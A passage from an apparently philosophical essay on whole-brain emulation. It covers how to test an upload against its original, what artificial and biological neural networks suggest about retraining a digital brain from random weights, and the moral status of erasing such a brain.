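The other tests check whether the copy matches the particular person. They include standard measures of attention, planning, language and movement, along with questions about the person's own past. In one memory test, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches an earlier one, for example the letter two places back. The copy's results should match the person's, so a dyslexic person's copy should be dyslexic too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the copy first runs, because becoming an upload could itself change someone's personality and goals.

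They accept that passing every test would be necessary but not sufficient. The tests of the network are the best protection against a mere imitation, because a program that had learned to answer like the original would not have the same pattern of neurons firing. But these tests need recordings of the original brain, and in people, electrodes can follow individual neurons only in very small areas. For most of the brain, the engineer could check only that the activity looked like a typical human's.

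Scanning also destroys the original, so the person would have to take the tests beforehand, preferably more than once. People's scores vary from day to day, and the copy's scores should not have to match the original's more closely than the original's own scores match from one month to the next. The person could also write down a hundred memories that they had never told anyone and seal the list. A copy that recalled nearly all of them would pass a test that no program trained on the person's letters and videos could pass. A network retrained through a childhood of its own might do well on tests of attention, planning and language, but it would recall none of the listed memories.

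## What artificial networks show about retraining from random weights

Engineers can retrain an artificial network from new random weights as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. They keep the architecture the same and compare the resulting networks. If these networks are all similar, a retrained brain might have much in common with the original, even though it would remember nothing of the original's life. If they are very different, the original would be just one of many minds that the same wiring could have supported.

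### A network with two hidden units

Consider a very small network that turns a camera towards a light. Its input *x* is how far the light is to the right of centre, with negative numbers for the left, and its output is how far the camera should turn. Between them are two units, which engineers call hidden units because they are neither input nor output. Each one multiplies *x* by an input weight, applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network adds the two results:

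output = *v*₁ tanh(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ tanh(*w*₂*x*).

Suppose the engineer trains the network on three examples, in which lights at −1, 0 and 1 should make the camera turn by −1, 0 and 1 respectively. One run ends with input weights of 1 and 2 and output weights of 0.68 and 0.5. For a light at 1, the first unit contributes 0.68 × 0.762 = 0.518 and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.482, which add up to 1.

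Other settings of the weights give the same output for every possible input. Since tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), reversing the sign of both of a unit's weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Each unit can have its signs reversed or not, which gives four settings, and swapping the two units doubles that to eight. Anyone comparing the weights one by one would think these eight networks were quite different. A network with ten hidden units would have about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

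A network may have completely different weights after retraining and still be the same network in every way that matters. But another run could end with input weights of 2 and 0.5 and output weights of 2 and −2, which is not one of the eight equivalent sets of weights.

| Position of the light | First network turns | Second network turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.48 |
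| 3 | 1.18 | 0.19 |

Both networks handle the three training examples almost perfectly, so more training on them would barely change either network. Beyond those examples, however, the second network turns the camera less as the light gets farther away. The random starting weights can determine which of the two networks training produces.

A digital brain allows far fewer harmless rearrangements than the camera network. The camera network's hidden units can reverse their signs because nothing fixes them as excitatory or inhibitory, but an excitatory neuron in the digital brain stays excitatory. The hidden units can also swap places because they have the same input and the same output. Two real neurons rarely have all the same partners, so swapping their weights would send signals to the wrong places. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a particular neuron in the digital brain does the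 same job before and after retraining, though the question would be fairly pointless for a unit in the camera network.

Two brains with the same cell types in the same positions could agree about everything in their training and still disagree about something new. A childhood contains far more than three examples, but it leaves out most of what an adult might encounter.

### Retraining a fly's visual system

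In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) came closer to the thought experiment. They modelled the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They knew from earlier work which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and whether it excites or inhibits. They didn't know 734 other numbers, which set the strength of a single synapse of each kind, how quickly each type of neuron responds, and its resting voltage.

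The team set these 734 numbers by training the model on clips from an animated film. They used backpropagation to adjust the numbers until a small second network could determine, from the model neurons' activity, how each part of the image was moving. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion without the fly model.

The team used no recordings of real neurons in training, so they could test the models against recordings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was correct about whether a cell responds to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer is known. The models also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, detect motion, with T4 responding to bright edges and T5 to dark ones.

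The team also trained models without the synapse counts. These kept the wiring and signs but started with random connection strengths, which is close to what the engineer does to the digital brain. After training, the cells that detect motion in a fly mostly detected it in the model too, but the model no longer reliably predicted which direction each cell preferred. In another version, the team kept the counts, gave the 734 numbers random values and left them untrained. Those models correctly predicted how cells respond to brightening and darkening but predicted their responses to motion poorly. So part of a cell's job follows from the wiring and signs without training, while other parts appear only with training.

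The trained models still differed in some respects, even though the wiring, signs and counts were all fixed. A real T4c cell responds to upward motion. The team's fifty models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 in the first group, 5.316 in the second and 5.357 in the third, so reversing the direction raised the error by less than half a per cent. The reversed models could perform this well because two other cell types, which inhibit T4c, had exchanged preferences for light and dark. The team started all fifty models from the same values, so random starting weights did not cause the differences between the fly models, and the random choice of clips during training presumably did.

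The same article describes a smaller experiment that closely resembles the second thought experiment. Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. For each one, they built a second network with the same connections and signs but random strengths, and trained it on the same task. They showed both networks 10,000 images and measured the correlation between each neuron's activity and its counterpart's. The median correlation was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 in networks with 80%, where 1 is a perfect match. When the second network was also given rough estimates of the original strengths, the median was above 0.9 at every density of connections.

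After losing every strength, then, most neurons in a sparse network went back to something like their old jobs.

Nobody has done anything comparable in living tissue, and the result may not extend to a brain. The team made the sparse networks by training them and removing connections step by step while keeping accuracy high, so the remaining wiring was partly a product of the original's learning, as an adult's connectome is. A network that started with a newborn's wiring would probably resemble the original less.

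The other reason is that the proportion of possible connections may be the wrong thing to compare. Each neuron in the sparse digit networks had about 13 inputs. A human neuron connects to only about one in 40 million of the brain's other neurons, but that still gives it about 2,000 inputs on average. It therefore has many more connection strengths to relearn, and more ways to end up doing something different from what it did before.

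If the engineer retrains the digital brain on recordings of the original's activity, keeping the wiring should make this much easier. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied pairs of simulated networks, a "teacher" and a "student". The student had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched recordings of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether it could predict the activity of the rest. With the wiring, recordings of a small number of neurons were enough for the student to predict the others well above chance. Without the wiring, it could not predict them.

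The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. One test case was the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, where a single angle describes most of the activity. The activity of a human brain planning a holiday must be more complicated, but nobody knows by how much. The student network's unknown parameters also belonged to its neurons, not its synapses, so less was erased than in the thought experiment.

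### Different settings with the same rhythm

Degeneracy is easiest to study in a circuit with very few cells. Crabs have one that produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. In this rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes a standard model of the circuit, with three cells and seven inhibitory synapses.

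Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder developed that model in 2004. They ran it with a huge number of combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) supports this finding with a collection of model circuits whose cells started and stopped firing in the same order and with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the fifteen adjustable numbers still varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

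Models of mammals' brains can also perform similarly with different weights. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate Gyrus Networks* (2025) concerns a part of the hippocampus that responds in clearly different ways to similar inputs, which may help an animal keep similar memories apart. From 47 model networks that did this successfully, the researchers picked four with similar activity and performance. The four networks had extremely different synaptic weights, and in one of them a whole class of cells never fired.

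Many settings of the weights work, so retraining can restore a network's function without finding the original ones. The pyloric model is even less sensitive to changes in its synapses, which are what the engineer randomises, than to changes in its ion channels. But because so many settings work, retraining is unlikely to lead back to the original weights. This matters little for a stomach rhythm, since every crab needs roughly the same one, but the memory of a particular birthday party would be lost unless something in the training supplied its details again.

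Like the two camera networks, circuits that seem identical can behave differently when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit, which shifts the timing of the rhythm. The size of the shift shows how strongly the neurons affect each other. Two retrained brains might likewise behave the same on an ordinary day but quite differently from each other after a sleepless night or a glass of wine.

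Biological detail can reduce this risk. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons and trained it within limits set by data on wiring, synapses and cell types. They trained it only on responses to brief displays of moving stripes, yet it also responded realistically to natural scenes. A digital brain would have more such limits than any present model, which is a reason to expect it to generalise better after retraining than the camera network did.

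### Ten networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much a network's random starting weights matter. They trained ten networks with the same architecture to sort small pictures into ten categories, varying only the starting weights. All ten reached similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

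The team then showed every network the same 1,000 test pictures. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how different the network's responses were, which gave 499,500 numbers for each layer. Two networks agree on this measure if the pictures that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other. Shuffling a network's units does not change these numbers, so the harmless rearrangements of the camera network would not count as disagreement.

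The ten networks were very alike in the first layer but diverged in deeper layers, until the numbers from one network accounted for only 44% of the variation in another's. The lowest figure was 71% for a second architecture and 62% for ten trained copies of AlexNet, a larger network that researchers often compare with the brain. Starting from different random weights mattered about as much as training on entirely different pictures of the same categories.

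The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual pictures. When the team averaged each network's responses to all the pictures in a category, agreement in the final layer of the first architecture rose from 44% to 88%. The networks had arranged the categories in much the same way, but differed in, for example, which cats they represented as similar. If the digital brain behaved similarly, two retrainings in the same family might produce the same general concepts with different associations. People also differ in this way, so this variation would make the retrained network less like the original but no less human.

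Mehrer and colleagues found that the networks grew less alike as they got better at the task. They also mention earlier work that used a different measure and found trained networks more alike than random ones. Whether training makes networks more or less alike depends partly on what one counts as a difference.

### What an architecture does without training

Networks with random weights can still produce useful activity. SciTechDaily's *Johns Hopkins study challenges billion dollar AI models* describes an experiment by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, published in 2025. They built dozens of untrained networks and compared their responses to pictures with the brain activity of people and other primates who had seen the same pictures. Adding units to most kinds of network made little difference, but adding them to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters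 at every position in an image, made the responses more brain-like. Some of these untrained networks rivalled networks trained on millions of pictures.

Bonner argues that if massive training were the crucial factor, changing the architecture alone could never produce brain-like systems. This seems right, but a network whose activity resembles the brain's can't necessarily do what the brain does. Researchers also usually measure the resemblance by fitting a weighted mixture of the network's units to brain recordings, which gives a network with a very large number of random units many ways to match them.

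*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that an untrained network matched human V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, better than a trained network did, although it performed much worse on a test with ten categories. The untrained network got 10% of its answers right, no better than guessing, while the trained network got 75%. Even the untrained network's match to V1 was weak, with a correlation of only 0.053.

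The advantage of untrained networks seems to be limited to early vision. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics of Human Visual Object Recognition* (2016) also reports that an untrained network did better than a trained one in V1 but worse in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025) similarly concludes that networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. This fits the fly models, which before training could distinguish brightening from darkening but were poor at motion.

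These results don't establish that a randomised human brain could partly see before retraining. A convolutional network with random weights still applies the same random filter everywhere in the image, and in the fly model all cells of one type share their settings. Randomising each of a brain's synapses separately would destroy that regularity, so one patch of visual cortex would respond to an edge differently from the next. Retraining would then have to restore the order that the artificial networks kept when their weights were randomised.

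### Whether trained networks converge

In the later stages of vision, training can matter more than the choice of architecture. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network architectures with activity in people's inferior temporal cortex as they looked at 62 pictures of objects. After being trained and fitted to the brain data, all nine networks predicted this activity well.

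*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) helps reconcile this with the differences that Mehrer and colleagues found. Some features of a network's responses are peculiar to it, while others recur in many networks, and the recurring features best match the human brain. They may simply be an efficient way to encode natural images. Another possibility is that networks learn what makes up a scene, such as its objects and materials, because that is the best way to solve hard tasks.

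In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder version of the second suggestion, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, even if some learn from text and others from images. If so, a retrained digital brain would represent the world much as its original did, just because both had to deal with the same world.

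Mehrer and colleagues found that their networks agreed far more about categories than about individual pictures. This is a reason to doubt convergence, because a coarse measure could make networks seem to converge while their finer structure remained different. Much of what people care about also isn't a fact about the outside world that any good learner would discover. For example, two networks could have the same accurate model of dogs while only one was afraid of them.

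### How rarely grid cells appear

Grid cells are neurons, first found in rats, that fire at places forming a hexagonal grid across the area the animal moves through. Some artificial networks develop similar units when researchers train them on path integration, which means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. These networks seemed to have learned the brain's solution without anyone building it in. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported such units in networks that navigate by sight, and grid-like behaviour even in networks whose task had nothing to do with space. They added that this required suitable training parameters.

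Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued in 2022 that whether a network develops grid cells depends mostly on how researchers set it up. They trained a large number of networks on path integration, and most learned to keep track of their position without developing grid cells. The cells tended to appear only when the researchers made particular choices, especially about how the network had to report its position.

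*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, is more favourable. It attributes the hexagonal pattern to the need to encode position efficiently. That need alone produces grid cells whose patterns point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns them. Yet none of the trained networks it covers had reproduced the mechanism that older, hand-built models use to update the grid as the animal moves. A network can therefore reproduce the brain's pattern of activity through a different mechanism.

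Both sides can agree that navigation does not, by itself, require grid cells. The pressures on the learner, such as a need to encode position efficiently, also matter. If the engineer in the second thought experiment used backpropagation and rewarded the digital brain only for correct behaviour, it might learn to find its way home by a method no human brain uses. Keeping the brain's own learning rules, noise and limits on neural firing would make a human solution more likely.

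The artificial networks also differ from a growing brain because researchers usually choose their training examples. Mehrer and colleagues trained all ten of their networks on the same pictures, regardless of how each network responded. A child who happens to like dogs seeks them out, learns more about them and may come to like them even more. Two retrained networks raised in the same household could therefore become more different from each other than those ten did, because each would partly choose what it learned from. Their inherited drives would counteract this by making both look at faces, want company and avoid pain. Researchers could begin to measure the balance between these effects by giving networks with the same architecture different random weights, bodies and the freedom to explore.

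## What human brains show about lost, missing and unusual learning

No one has randomised the synapses of a human brain, but some people have lost much of what they had learned, and others have grown up blind, with half a brain or in a neglectful institution. Identical twins raised in different families are about the closest human equivalent to starting one genetic design twice. Each of these cases resembles part of the second thought experiment, though all of them involve living tissue.

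### Losing the memories of a lifetime

Clive Wearing, an English musician and musicologist, was in his mid-forties when a herpes virus infected his brain in 1985. The infection left him able to remember new events for only a few seconds. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, recounts how Wearing repeatedly covered and uncovered a chocolate in his palm, and thought each time that it was a new one. For years he wrote in his diaries that he was now awake for the first time, then crossed out each entry when he wrote the next. He also lost nearly all memory of his earlier life, including the years in which he met his wife, Deborah.

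Yet he knew that Deborah was his wife and embraced her whenever she came back into the room. He could sight-read, play the organ, conduct his old choir and do quick sums in his head. His knowledge of facts suffered more. He had been a scholar of Renaissance music, but when Sacks asked him to name every composer he knew, he named six.

Sacks is not an entirely reliable witness. Psychiatric Times (2026) discusses a *New Yorker* investigation which found that he admitted in his journals that he made up parts of his case histories. But the evidence for Wearing's memory loss doesn't depend on Sacks. *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis* (Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur, 1995) describes an unusually severe amnesia for both events and facts, and Rathbone et al. (2009) note that Wearing's scores on a standard interview about his own past were abnormal for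 every period of his life.

Researchers have tested another patient, LSJ, more thoroughly. She was a professional illustrator who drew *New Yorker* covers, played the viola and flew her own planes. At 57 she caught the same kind of infection, which destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories of events. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, interviewed her about her past for a total of 90 minutes and asked about fifteen kinds of event, such as birthday parties and graduations. She didn't recall a single specific episode. She wasn't sure whether she had ever married, although she had been married for about ten years. She could name only 2 of 60 famous faces, while people of a similar age named 53 on average.

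But LSJ's IQ was 92, within the normal range, and her vocabulary, reading and spelling were average. She could sight-read unfamiliar viola music with feeling, and her new drawings were recognisably hers.

Reading, drawing and playing the viola are learned skills, so most of what LSJ's brain had learned must have survived. The infection destroyed a limited region and left the rest of her cortex largely intact. Randomising every weight in the cortex would erase her vocabulary and bowing technique as well as memories of her birthdays. The randomised network could learn again after losing almost everything, whereas LSJ can hardly add to what she kept.

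People can know what they are like without remembering anything they did. A patient called D.B. lost all memory of specific experiences after his heart stopped. *Sameness and the self* reports that he still rated his own personality consistently, and much as his daughter rated him. K.C., who lost his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident, could also describe his own traits accurately. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, however, the accident changed him from an extroverted thrill-seeker into someone quiet and reserved.

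These patients' cases support the view that a person can survive losing their memories of events. But the patients keep a good part of what Unger calls the distinctive psychology, so their cases don't show whether anyone could survive losing everything at once.

Wearing's feeling of having just woken up also bears on consciousness. Wilson and colleagues attributed it to a delusion rather than to his amnesia. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) has since described three people with severe amnesia who said similar things, one of whom felt that he had just woken from a three-minute nap. All three had damage mainly in and around the hippocampus. This makes a link with memory more likely, but amnesia can't be the whole explanation, because most people with amnesia don't report the feeling. The patients were awake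 and could describe what they saw, so someone can be conscious but sincerely believe that they were unconscious a moment ago. A retrained network's statements about when its experience began might be just as unreliable.

### One genetic design, two childhoods

Identical twins start life with practically the same genes. When different families adopt them, their brains learn from different experiences. Most research on such twins compares their IQ scores.

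Horvath and Fabricant (2025), in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*, summarise the usual finding. The twins differ by about 8 points on average and their scores have a correlation of about 0.75, where 0 would mean that they were no more alike than strangers and 1 that they always scored the same. The two figures are closely related. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if they follow a bell curve and the correlation between the members of a pair is *r*, then

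average difference = 16.9 × √(1 − *r*).

The table applies this formula to average differences from Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ*.

| Pair | Average difference in IQ points | Correlation that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 6 | 0.87 |
| Identical twins raised apart | 8 | 0.78 |
| Other siblings | 12 | 0.50 |
| Strangers | 16.9 | 0 |

On this measure, growing up in different families makes identical twins only slightly less alike, and they are still more alike than ordinary siblings who share a home.

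The studies have well-known weaknesses. Separated twins are rare, so samples are small. The twins shared a womb, and some also spent their first months together, met during childhood or lived with relatives. Adoption agencies tend to choose stable homes, so the twins' families may have been similar. The British psychologist Cyril Burt, who published one of the largest early samples, probably invented some of his data.

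In a further criticism, Horvath and Fabricant used published biographies of twins to sort 87 pairs by how much their education had differed. According to ScienceAlert's *Identical twins can have significant IQ differences, shock study reveals*, pairs with very different schooling were about 15 IQ points apart, nearly as much as strangers. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2.

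Only ten pairs had such different schooling, though. A twin who found lessons hard, perhaps because of an illness, may also have left school early, so the difference in ability could partly have caused the difference in schooling. And PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* describes a study that followed young identical twins in separate homes and found that their scores grew more alike with age. It seems safe to conclude that schooling matters, and that the usual correlation applies only to the fairly similar upbringings most of these twins had.

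A single pair of twins reveals very little about heritability. Genetic Literacy Project's *South Korean twins separated early in life* (2022) presents a 16-point IQ difference between twins who grew up in different countries as a reason to rethink how much of intelligence is inherited. But if the correlation between such twins' IQs is 0.75, about one pair in eight will differ by at least that much.

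If an engineer gave the digital brain a newborn's wiring and weights and brought it up in an ordinary family, the result would be rather like a late-born twin of the original. The twin studies suggest that its general ability would probably be similar, but not that the two minds would match in detail. IQ is a coarse measure, like an average over whole categories of pictures in the artificial networks, and twins with identical scores can speak different languages and have no memories in common.

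Twins have different connectomes, so a network that kept the adult's wiring might resemble the original brain more closely than any twin's brain would.

### Growing up without care

Twins raised apart almost always grow up in families, so they can't show what happens to a human brain when ordinary care is missing. Romania's state institutions for children before 1989 provide better evidence, because many were overcrowded and short of food, and staff gave the children little individual attention.

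After Romania's communist government fell, families in England adopted some of the children living in Romanian institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study enrolled 165 of them, along with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom who had never been in such an institution. The Romanian children had spent between one and 43 months in institutions, and most had entered in the first weeks of life.

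*Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why this is unusually good evidence. In most studies of neglect, it is hard to tell whether poor care caused a child's problems or the problems led to poor care. Here nearly all the children entered too young for any difficulties to be obvious, and hardly any left before the government fell, so families hadn't already taken away the healthiest ones.

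Children who left the institutions within six months did about as well as the British adoptees, but those who stayed longer had a much higher risk of lasting problems. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of the 101 children who stayed longer developed "quasi-autism", a pattern of marked autistic features that followed severe deprivation.

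The researchers reassessed 164 of the adoptees when most were between 22 and 25. Even after about twenty years in fairly comfortable homes, those who had spent more than six months in institutions were more likely to have autistic-type symptoms, trouble with attention, emotional problems and a tendency to be too familiar with strangers. They did not have lasting cognitive impairment. *Early severe institutional deprivation* found no sign that people with particular problems had dropped out, which could have distorted the result.

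Early deprivation did lasting harm to how many of these people related to others, but much less to their general reasoning. This can be read as evidence for the importance of experience, since the children had human genes and these weren't enough for ordinary social development. It can also be read as evidence for innate design, because most of the children didn't develop quasi-autism, and all of them learned to talk and live among people despite very little early help.

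The children suffered hunger and illness as well as a lack of company, and these may account for some of the harm. The researchers also didn't decide which children stayed longer. Nearly all the children entered soon after birth, so those who had been there longest were also the oldest when they left, and the study can't show whether the problem was the total amount of deprivation or missing something at a particular age. *Is there evidence of a causal link* also discusses the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which dealt with selection more directly by randomly assigning some children to foster care and others to stay in institutions.

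For the retrained network, this suggests that a human architecture and a good later environment may not make up for a bad start. If an engineer gave it two years of text before giving it a body and a family, it might become clever but uneasy with people. But even the most deprived of these children had bodies and occasionally saw faces, so we can't tell from the study how a human brain would develop in a bat's body with no people at all.

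### Light in the auditory cortex

Sensory areas of the brain can also develop with input from a different sense. In a series of experiments, surgeons operated on one-day-old ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into a relay station that normally carries signals about sound. Signals about light then reached the auditory cortex.

When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles. Neurons that responded to similar angles were clustered together, much as they are in visual cortex. The researchers had rewired only one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the usual visual pathway on the rewired side, the ferrets could still detect light through the rewired pathway. They largely lost that ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well.

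In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but not the usual conclusion that the area took on a new function. The ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require neurons that distinguish angles. Visual and auditory cortex have similar layers and connections, and may do much the same thing with any input they get. Makin and Krakauer doubt the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

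That explanation fits Byrnes's idea that cortical areas learn with roughly the same algorithm. It also suggests that the parts of a randomised cortex could relearn their usual functions, because signals from the eyes would still go to the visual areas.

### Visual cortex without sight

The visual cortex of people who have been blind from birth often becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of mistakes blind people made when reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer are sceptical of the obvious interpretation, that unused visual cortex has switched to touch and language, because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the brain's touch area, and because the pulses' effects can spread to other regions.

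The area also keeps much of its normal layout. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a review from August 2026, describes a region that responds to moving images in sighted people and to moving sounds or touches in blind people. Other regions respond most strongly to the same categories, such as faces or tools, whether people see them or learn about them through sound. Researchers still disagree about how this happens, according to the review.

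Some of the non-visual responses may be present in everyone. Seydell-Greenwald, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex*, found that speech activates this area in sighted people too. But *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* compared 20 blind and 20 sighted people and found that spoken words increased activity in the visual cortex of the blind group and reduced it in the sighted group. The difference may depend on the task or the baseline. Either way, blindness could strengthen existing connections without creating new ones.

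If that is right, human wiring limits what each part of the cortex can become, even when its main input is missing. A retrained network would then tend to develop a recognisably human division of labour even if its early experience was unusual. But the faint response to speech in a sighted person's visual cortex depends on the strengths of synapses as well as their locations, so randomising the strengths could erase the tendency that would have guided retraining.

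### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epileptic seizures. The children usually have weakness on one side of the body and lose part of their field of vision, but many can talk, go to school and make friends.

*Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children who had this operation at an average age of about seven. Their cognitive scores changed little afterwards. Many children who need the operation already have serious learning difficulties, so a stable score can still be a low one, but this stability is remarkable after the loss of half the cortex. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes four adults with one intact hemisphere whose general cognitive abilities were "strikingly intact". Their ability to understand other people's feelings varied, although the researchers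 could still identify the brain networks that usually support it. In *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection*, nine patients who had lost anything from a small piece of cortex to a whole hemisphere had largely normal visual perception.

Doctors are more likely to write up a surprising success than a disappointing result, so individual cases may give too hopeful a picture of recovery. Makin and Krakauer point out that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often recover poorly. When language develops in the right hemisphere after damage to the left, it uses homologous areas, meaning the ones that match the damaged areas on the other side. These have similar connections and already help with language in most people.

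These cases show that a human mind can do without a very large part of the brain's usual architecture. They are weaker evidence about relearning everything, because a seven-year-old who loses one hemisphere still has seven years of learning in the other. A closer comparison is hemihydranencephaly, a rare condition in which one hemisphere is almost entirely missing from before birth. Most reported patients have learned a wide range of abilities. Their single hemisphere learned nearly everything by itself, but it started with a newborn's synapses rather than random ones.

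People can sometimes function well even when they lose the use of a hemisphere in adulthood. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man who had lost the use of one hemisphere six years earlier, after a massive stroke. But he still had a lifetime of learning in his other hemisphere, while a network retrained from random weights would start with none.

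### Why an adult brain might not retrain

Many abilities develop best during a critical period, a stretch of early life when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on a particular circuit. The classic example comes from the 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a newborn kitten's eyes shut for several months. When they opened the eye, the kitten could hardly use it, and most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect.

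Makin and Krakauer argue that most of the neurons involved receive signals from both eyes to begin with, so experience only has to strengthen the open eye's signals and weaken the closed eye's. Researchers used to describe this change as the open eye taking over the closed eye's territory. Makin and Krakauer also cite evidence that kittens can regain much of the lost vision if they use both eyes together. A critical period may therefore close less firmly than textbooks suggest, but a young brain still changes more readily than an adult one.

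Particular cells and molecules control the timing. In the cortex, a critical period opens when certain fast-firing inhibitory neurons mature. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that drugs which boost inhibition can open it early, and that removing an enzyme needed for inhibition can delay it permanently. Later, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around many of these neurons and helps hold their synapses in place. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, describe experiments in which disrupting the nets in adult animals restored plasticity like that of a critical period. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several other "brakes" with a similar effect.

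Adults keep learning, but someone who takes up Italian at fifty already has circuits that separate speech from noise and control the tongue, so fairly small changes are enough. The brakes are useful because they protect circuits that work. If an engineer scanned an adult brain, brakes included, and then randomised its weights, the brakes would protect random values instead.

The adult brain's other ways of adjusting itself might not help much. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement* (2026) notes that homeostatic plasticity, which keeps a neuron's activity within a normal range, becomes more important once a critical period has closed. In a randomised network, this plasticity might produce steady but useless activity. Random weights would also upset the balance between excitation and inhibition on which critical periods depend, so the network might never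 enter one by itself.

An engineer would therefore probably have to restore a newborn's plasticity. This is easier in a computer model than in an animal, because the brakes on plasticity are numbers that can be changed. Choosing the right values would be difficult, because a scan of an adult doesn't record how plastic each area was in infancy. The order in which areas settle may also matter. If areas that recognise objects settled before the areas that detect edges for them, they might learn from input that was still changing. The animal experiments don't resolve this, because they restored plasticity in brains whose other circuits already worked.

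Restoring infant plasticity also changes the learning rules, which are part of the architecture. The engineer may have to choose between keeping the adult's rules, which might never produce a working mind, and using an infant's, which would preserve less of the original brain.

### Human brains throughout

Nobody doubts that Wearing, LSJ, the Romanian adoptees or a child with one hemisphere has a human brain, so a human brain doesn't require an adult's memories, a normal upbringing or a second hemisphere. This is good evidence that a brain doesn't stop being human because it has lost what it learned or learned something unusual. However, all these brains are living human organs and the retrained network is not, so we can't be as confident that it is a human brain.

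The cases are more useful for predicting what kind of mind retraining would produce. If the brain started with a newborn's weights and plasticity and had good care from the beginning, the cases give reason to expect a human-like mind with roughly the original's general ability and none of its memories. No human case shows what would happen if every synaptic weight were randomised, including those that newborns inherit.

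## Moral status, and whether erasing the weights would be a killing

Randomising the weights of a running copy might kill someone, injure someone or merely wipe some data. Deciding which requires a view about what makes a being matter morally. Only some such views make moral status depend on being human.

### What depends on being human

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status. A thing has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that there are things we must or mustn't do to it for its own sake. A laptop has no moral status, so someone who smashes one may wrong its owner but not the laptop.

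Bostrom and Yudkowsky focus on two possible grounds for moral status. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. Sapience, or personhood, is a set of more advanced capacities that includes self-awareness and acting for reasons. Many people think a mouse has some moral status because it is sentient, and that an adult human has more because they are also sapient. But babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't seem to be sapient, and few people think they matter less than anyone else.

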